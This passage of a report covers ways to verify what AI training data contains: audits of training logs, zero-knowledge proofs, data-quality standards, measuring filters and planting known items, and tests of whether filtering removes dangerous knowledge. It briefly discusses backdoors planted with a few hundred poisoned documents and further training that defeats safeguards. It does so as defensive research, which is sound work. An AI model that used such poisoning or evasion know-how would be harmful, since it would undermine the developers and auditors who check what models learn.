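A genuine segment should have a small error. Re-running is expensive, so the auditor needs a cheap way to choose which segments to re-run.

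The third safeguard tests whether the developer trained on the documents as reported. Models overfit to whatever they have just trained on, and the effect soon fades, as Banaei and colleagues measured in OLMo 2. For a sample of documents from each segment, the auditor measures how much the log-likelihood rose during that segment, compared with documents that the seed had excluded from training. If the report is accurate, the rise should be largest in the segment where the documents appear.

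The auditor can also estimate an upper limit on the share of a segment's reported documents that the developer skipped. The auditor first finds the cut-off that separates the 10% of unused documents whose log-likelihood rose least from the rest. If 4% of the segment's documents fall below the same cut-off, the developer skipped at most about 4/10, or 40%, of the segment. A high limit is a reason to re-run the segment, but it doesn't prove cheating, because the true share may be much lower.

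Choi and colleagues simulated several kinds of fraud on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens:

| Fraud | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and no trace of the documents from before the join |
| Hiding that jump with invented copies in between | No sign of overfitting to the reported documents |
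| Skipping some of the reported documents | Too many documents with a small rise, even when only 5% were missing |
| Secretly adding documents | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by re-running the segment |

The overfitting test can't detect secret additions, because the auditor doesn't have the secret documents. The team could see the change in weights when it added 50% more text of the same kind to a segment, or 5% more of a different kind (code from GitHub).

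With a 1% sample of the documents, the new checks use about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself, not counting re-running any of the training. GPT-2's run had 18 segments, so re-running one would add more than 5%.

The most serious gap is that the protocol misses small additions. Choi and colleagues say it can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. Souly, Rando and colleagues used 250 malicious documents in their largest run. Even if a developer put all of them into one of 18 equal segments, they would make up about 0.003% of that segment, far below the 5% in the GPT-2 experiment.

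A developer might also hide a large change in the weights by secretly lowering the learning rate, or edit the weights slightly by hand. The overfitting signal seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because nobody can hash the model's own attempts beforehand, so part of Olmo 3's post-training would go unchecked. Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal and don't claim to have ruled out every attack.

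The auditor also needs access to the data, weights and code, which most developers keep secret. One proposal is for developers to hand over only hashes at first, then supply the files on a secure cluster during the check.

### Proving it without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer keep the data and weights secret. The developer publishes a commitment to each, similar to a hash, then proves that a stated calculation on the committed data and weights gives a stated result. The auditor learns that the result is correct but nothing else about the data.

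Much of the work in training is matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets an auditor check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the developer has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 7 and claims that they total 15. The developer writes them as a formula that gives the four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1:

f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y + 5xy

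1. The developer adds the formula's values for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 4 + 7x. The auditor checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 4 and 11, total 15.
2. The auditor picks a random x, say 10, where 4 + 7x is 74. The developer sends f(10, y) = 13 + 48y. The auditor checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 13 and 61, total 74.
3. The auditor picks a random y, say 6, where 13 + 48y is 301. The developer proves from the original commitment that f(10, 6) is 301.

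A developer who claimed a total of 16 would have to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines meet at one point at most, and the auditor picks a number from an enormous range, so the lie would almost certainly fail a later check. Each step halves the number of terms, so a sum of a trillion terms takes about 40 steps. Real proofs add steps to keep the numbers secret.

Such a proof is quick to check but very slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the developer has to redo the calculation in a form of whole-number arithmetic that AI chips handle badly, and account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, those values and the work on them take up 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and they fit on one chip only because the program handles one layer at a time.

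According to figures cited by Chantasantitam and colleagues, proving the training of a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, takes 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training itself. The largest example of full neural network training listed in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, where each training step took 882 seconds to prove. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take six months, without accounting for GPT-2 being twelve times as large.

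### Proofs of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning with LoRA takes much less computation to prove, because most of the weights stay fixed. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved all the calculations in LoRA training steps for models of up to 13 billion parameters. According to Xia and colleagues, each step took two to four minutes to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Ten thousand steps would take 29 days to prove at the slowest rate.

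*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) ties the proof more closely to the data. Its Merkle tree contains a hash of each training example together with the example's source, licence and cleaning program. The proof shows that every batch came from the tree and that the run kept to set limits, such as at most 5% medical examples. Each step took 16.8 or 31.2 seconds to prove, depending on the LoRA rank, and checking the final proof took under 0.2 seconds. The proof uses approximate arithmetic, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text. These times are hard to compare with zkLoRA's because Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported.

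A proof could also settle a dispute between two parties who both want to keep their data private. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, considers a bank that suspects another company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank commits to its records before training, and the company commits to its training set. An auditor can then check the training and any overlap between the two datasets without seeing any records. Sharma tested this on linear and logistic regression, at about 3 seconds per step. The proof uses one commitment to check the training and another to check the overlap, but doesn't verify that both contain the same data, so a company might be able to train on one dataset and have the auditor check another.

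Some proofs with "training" in their name don't cover training data. Liang and colleagues, for example, prove how well a finished model predicts texts that the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. They estimate 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model by adding up the times for separate operations. An author could use such a proof to run a membership test on a secret model and trust the scores, but the test would be no better at distinguishing texts that were in the training data from texts that weren't.

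### The largest models so far

| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-signed records (Atlas) | Fine-tuning from 2-billion-parameter base models | Under 8% more training time |
| Proof-of-Training-Data | 1 billion parameters for the overfitting test, 124 million for the full set of simulated frauds | 1.3% of training computing, plus re-runs |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step |
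| Zero-knowledge proof of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | Up to 249 seconds per step |

Chantasantitam and colleagues also mention their earlier system PAL\*M, which attests large generative models on GPUs with secure modes, but they don't give the models' sizes.

The proof for the 13-billion-parameter model covers only its fine-tuning from a finished base model, so the auditor still has to trust the developer's account of the pretraining data, which is nearly all of the text. None of these papers demonstrates a proof for the pretraining of a model anywhere near the size of today's leading ones.

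The auditor also has to know that the deployed model is the one covered by the proof. Anyone can check this for downloadable weights by comparing hashes, but if the model is available only as an online service, users need separate evidence that each answer came from that model. According to Xia and colleagues, proving a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model takes close to 15 minutes.

### Proofs about bytes

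Even with unlimited computing power, these methods could only prove that a training run used particular bytes and that those bytes have properties a program can check. A developer could prove that a corpus contains no exact copy of any question in a benchmark, or that a privacy filter ran on every document and removed everything it flagged. The proof would not reveal a reworded question or a phone number that the filter missed.

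The licence records in Akgül and colleagues' system have the same limitation. If someone enters a permissive licence for a pirated novel, the developer can still produce a valid proof that every example had a permitted licence. Hashing the faulty licence records that the Data Provenance Initiative found on hosting sites would only preserve the errors.

Tan and colleagues note that integrity checks also can't rule out a backdoor, because a malicious document has a valid hash like any other. If a developer unknowingly collects such a document, a correct proof will confirm that the model trained on it.

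## Can a sound process stand in for inspected content?

A proof that a filter ran on every document doesn't show that the filter worked. People who rely on the process need reason to believe that it produces clean data, even though nobody has read most of that data. Aviation engineers have argued for decades about a similar problem, because a flight-control program has too many possible states to check them all.

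### Software that nobody can fully test

DO-178C is the standard that aviation regulators generally accept for airliner software. It sorts software into levels by how much harm a failure could do. At Level A, the most critical, developers must meet 71 objectives. For instance, they must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and their tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Some of this is evidence about the product, since the tests run on the finished code. But a developer who meets every objective still can't claim a particular failure rate.

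DO-200B takes a similar approach to aeronautical data, such as the positions of runways and waypoints that navigation computers use. Companies that process these data have to set requirements for properties such as accuracy, completeness and traceability, and guard against errors as the data pass from one company to the next. This kind of assurance is easier to trust for runways than for web pages, because a runway's position has a correct value that a surveyor can measure again, while whether a page is harmful or educational depends on how those terms are defined.

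The usual argument for prescribing a process is that testing can't show very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, work this out for a system that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. Engineers can shorten the wait by running many copies at once:

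| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is also weak evidence about the failure rate. If a test is to rarely accept a system that fails ten times too often, it must run until there have been three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli also reject two shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs, but for six experimental programs, finding the last bug they would need to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write versions of the program and let the versions vote, which would give very low failure rates if the versions failed independently. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs,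 versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

Some critics of process standards accept these limits but still want evidence about the product wherever engineers can get it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that science can justify "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least some useful cases. Standards are unlikely to require this measurement because it isn't possible in every case, so a team that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

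The NASA argument gives process standards only limited support. Butler and Finelli point out that if no test can show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, no experiment can show that a development method produces such programs. Confidence that a method achieves that reliability has to rest on judgement.

The same arithmetic applies to random samples of a corpus. By the rule of three, an auditor would have to read 3 billion documents and find nothing wrong to show that at most one in a billion is bad. But a corpus is finite, so a program can scan all of it. Getting the program to recognise a bad document is harder.

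### What the data standards ask for

Researchers at the University of York adapted safety engineering to machine learning in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). A team that follows AMLAS first writes requirements for its data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. It then logs every decision it makes in collecting and processing the data, and checks the data against the requirements. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a system that brakes for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

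AMLAS combines assurance from the process with assurance from inspecting the data. To show that labels are accurate, for example, a team can describe how it made them (at least three people agreed on each one) and have an expert check a random sample. The guidance illustrates completeness with a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and the team can list those for which it has no image.

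Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose language model, because nobody can list everything people will ask it. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes AMLAS as guidance for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. Parts of post-training fit that description, but pretraining on web pages does not, because it has no labels for an expert to check.

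ISO/IEC 5259, a series of international standards on data quality, is broader. Its second part, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), covers text and images as well as tables, and lists 23 characteristics to measure, including accuracy, balance, traceability and representativeness. Some of its vocabulary still suits tables best. An "empty data item" is easy to find in a column of blood-pressure readings, but it's unclear what would count as one in a web page. The standard also defines the term "target population" as the population about which a project's developers want to draw conclusions. Developers need to specify this population before they can say whether a dataset is representative.

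The other parts of the ISO/IEC series are mainly about process. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, without defining detailed methods or metrics. Part 4 covers data from planning and acquisition to disposal, and includes guidance for unsupervised and reinforcement learning. A web-scale developer could therefore follow much of the series and show that it manages quality in an orderly way, without showing what its corpus contains.

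European law requires assurance about both process and content for the data used in high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the AI Act's text as amended in 2026, paragraph 2 requires providers to attend to where the data came from, how they cleaned and labelled them, what they assumed and which biases might do harm. Paragraph 3 requires the data themselves to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the intended purpose.

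The table shows how well requirements of these kinds carry over to a web corpus.

| Requirement | Can a developer meet it for trillions of tokens? |
|---|---|
| Record the data's origin and every processing decision | Yes, from the start of collection |
| Have experts check a random sample | Yes, but this finds only common defects |
| Check that labels are correct | Only for the labelled part, such as example answers |
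| Cover every relevant condition | Only for a narrow use with a list of conditions |
| Represent the target population | Only after somebody defines that population |
| Remove errors as far as possible | Only errors that a program or a reviewer can recognise |

Article 10 is hardest to apply when a company builds a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, on someone else's language model. The company can inspect the job applications it used for fine-tuning, but not the pretraining data. If the article's requirements also cover that data, the company would have to rely on the model developer's description of it.

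European standards bodies are working on the details. In June 2025, the working group's convenor outlined a draft with chapters on governance, raw data and annotations (Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). The draft also covers the "semantic independence" of test data, which Olmo 3's developers could not have established by comparing wording. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned standard from the same group with metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

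### From process to content

Anyone who infers that data are clean because the process was sound is making four claims:

1. The developer followed the process.
2. The process catches a measured share of what it should catch.
3. The corpus resembles the data on which the developer measured that share.
4. No data bypassed the process.

The inference fails if any of these premises is false. Signed logs and hardware attestation can support the claim that a particular program ran on particular files, but they can't show that it worked as intended. For example, the Olmo team's first program for deleting test questions ran, but a preprocessing fault kept it from recognising SQuAD v2.

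The catch rate has to be measured on documents that somebody has already examined, so process-based assurance about content always includes some content-based assurance. A good process greatly reduces the number of documents people have to inspect, but they always have to inspect some.

Resemblance is the hardest of the four to establish. A filter's catch rate can fall sharply on unfamiliar material. The detector of AI text, for example, caught 72% of English benchmark texts but only 36% of those in other languages. A developer can test a filter separately on each language and type of site, but can't rule out unfamiliar kinds of bad documents without knowing what the corpus contains, which is the original problem.

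Data can bypass a filter when a team adds a dataset late or assumes that its makers already cleaned it. The ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data may have missed the wording check in a similar way. A model trained on unfiltered pages can also generate synthetic data that puts what it learned from them back into a filtered corpus.

### A filter that catches 99%

Suppose a corpus of 10 billion documents contains 10 million that the developer wants to ban. The developer tests a filter on 500 known examples that played no part in building it, and the filter catches 495. It missed 1%, so about 100,000 banned documents should remain after filtering. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only five misses. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 0.33% to 2.3%, or roughly 33,000 to 232,000 documents.

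This test takes much less work than reading the filtered corpus. If 100,000 banned documents remained, they would make up about one in every 100,000 documents. An auditor would have to read about 300,000 random documents to have a 95% chance of finding one. The filter test needs only 500 documents because all of them are banned. For rare items that people already know how to recognise, measuring the process is usually better than sampling its output.

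However, the range accounts only for chance in the choice of the 500 examples. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Banned documents left |
|---|---|
| The filter misses 1% and every document goes through it | 100,000 |
| 2% of the corpus bypasses the filter | 298,000 |
| A second filter misses 1% of what the first missed | 1,000 |
| A second filter misses 36% of what the first missed | 36,000 |
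| The corpus has 5 million more banned documents of a kind absent from the test, and the filter catches half of them | 2.6 million |

If banned documents are spread evenly, letting 2% of the data bypass the filter admits twice as many of them as the filter's own mistakes do. Multiplying two miss rates of 1% would assume that the two checks err independently, a mistake that Knight and Leveson's experiment exposed in software. Pangram's commercial detector missed 36% of the AI-written texts that the open version had missed.

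The last row is the most worrying, because the test would not reveal it. The 500 examples are documents that somebody recognised as bad. If the testers don't know a slang term or can't read a language, documents that use it are missing from the test. They are probably also missing from the estimate of 10 million, since a developer would normally get that figure by dividing the filter's correct catches by its catch rate.

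For some threats, even a filter that catches 99% of banned documents misses far too many. Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a hidden behaviour with 250 documents. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 250 of 10 million banned documents remain would require the filter to catch all of about 120,000 test examples. For planted documents, the examples would also have to resemble what an attacker would write, but the attacker can change the wording after learning how the filter works.

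### Planting known items

A developer can test several of the four claims at once with a seeded check. Before processing begins, an auditor secretly adds documents that the process should remove, then counts how many survive. Canaries, by contrast, are meant to survive and leave a trace in the model.

Suppose an auditor plants 1,000 banned documents, 50 in each of 20 sources, and 60 survive. If all 50 from one source are among them, that source almost certainly bypassed the filter. In the other 19 sources, 10 of 950 survived, so the filter misses about 1.1% there, with a 95% range of 0.5% to 1.9%. Testing the filter alone would have revealed these misses but not the bypass.

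Several precautions matter:

- The people who run the filter must not know which documents are planted. AMLAS has a similar rule for its final test data, which the team must hide from the model's developers.
- The auditor should plant them as raw web pages, so that the check includes the program that extracts the text.
- The log should record which step removed each document. If the auditor plants near-copies, deduplication may delete most of them, and the filter would get credit for catches it never made.
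- The auditor needs a list of checksums or identifiers to delete the survivors before training.

Seeding can also help estimate how many real banned documents remain. Suppose 100 planted documents survive the filter, and a new search of the filtered corpus finds 40 of them along with 8,000 real ones. If the search is equally good at finding both kinds, it found about 40% of the real ones too, so the filtered corpus contained about 20,000. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by releasing marked fish and seeing what share of a later catch is marked.

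Real documents may be harder to find than planted ones, in which case both estimates are too low. If the same model writes the planted documents and the filter's training examples, the filter will probably catch nearly all of the planted ones. Examples from earlier failures, in many languages and formats, are a better choice, though an auditor still can't plant a kind of document that nobody has thought of.

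### When one kind of evidence contradicts the other

Inspecting content can show that a process failed even when everyone followed it. For example, CommonPool's face-finding program missed people in hundreds of the images that researchers checked. The AMLAS guidance also describes a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men made up 93.6% of the patients in its training data. Counting patients by sex would reveal the imbalance, but a reviewer who checked only whether the team had followed its plan might miss it if the plan didn't require balance.

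Some claims about training data can't be checked by inspecting the data, so the only evidence for them is the process that produced it. A web page looks the same whether or not its owner gave permission to copy it. A reader also can't see the traits that one model passes to another through lists of numbers in subliminal learning.

Process records and content inspection are seldom interchangeable as evidence. A search is better than a process record for showing that a corpus has no exact copy of a test question. A good record is better than any amount of reading for establishing permission or authorship. Developers need both for harmful content, because a filter has to screen the corpus and people have to measure how well the filter works.

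### What the model's behaviour adds

A third kind of evidence comes from testing the trained model. If a developer removes a subject from the corpus and the model cannot answer questions about it, the removal probably worked. In the most careful experiment of this type, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons, using harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

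They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data, and the others on data with documents on the subject removed. For the filter, Llama 3.3 extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents, and any web document with at least two of those terms counted as suspect. The strong version discarded every suspect document, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage. The weaker version used the same filter for pretraining, but in the final stage it passed suspect documents to a classifier and removed 4.96% of that stage's documents.

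O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Most documents with two biological terms are presumably harmless, so the strong filter discards many useful documents in order to miss fewer harmful ones. They saw no loss on general tests of knowledge and common sense, though such tests might not detect losses that would matter to a biologist.

A model can beat chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. On the public test the researchers started from, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options together, and they compared the probability it assigned to each one. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance.

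O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The attack was still modest, taking about 17 hours on two chips. They suggest that collecting good training text may be the greater obstacle for an attacker, because the dataset they used and its test cost more than $200,000 to make.

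The unfiltered model had the same design and amount of training as the filtered models, so their low scores can't be due to their size and are good evidence about the data. But a score near chance doesn't show that the filter removed every relevant document, because a few may have remained without teaching the model enough to affect the test. The filter's key terms also came from documents that the test's makers had assembled for the same project, so the filter may work less well on dangerous material that the test doesn't cover.

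Filtering the training data also gives limited protection. A filtered model answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so a model with web search can bypass the filtering by reading what the developer removed. Adding a second safeguard after pretraining helped, but no combination of safeguards held up when the model was both trained further and given such passages.

The result may not extend to behaviour that doesn't depend on particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues compare their findings with work on toxic text, in which filtering sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but much less well for general tendencies. If so, a model could still behave badly after a filter had removed nearly every example of bad behaviour.

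A commercial release from 2026 had a much weaker result. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model has to exploit real flaws in software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version completed 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material. The previous model, Kimi K3, had completed 33.3%, so removing the material reduced the improvement from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7, or by only about a sixth.

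Differences between the two cases could explain the gap. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all their models' training data. K3.1 Pro builds on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the cuts probably left the original pretraining untouched. The targets also differed. Facts about a virus come from documents about that virus, but finding a flaw in a program draws on ordinary skill at reading and debugging code. Moonshot had greatly increased reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, and the model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents.

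A score of 81% therefore doesn't show that Moonshot's filter failed. The model would score about the same whether the filter missed much of the hacking material or removed nearly all of it and the model learned the same skills from other programming tasks. A seeded check could distinguish the two explanations. If many of the seeded items got through the filter, that would suggest the filter was responsible, whereas if few did, the skills more likely came from the rest of the training.

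Outsiders need such results from the developer and rarely get them. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much there was, or how they checked that the filter had worked.
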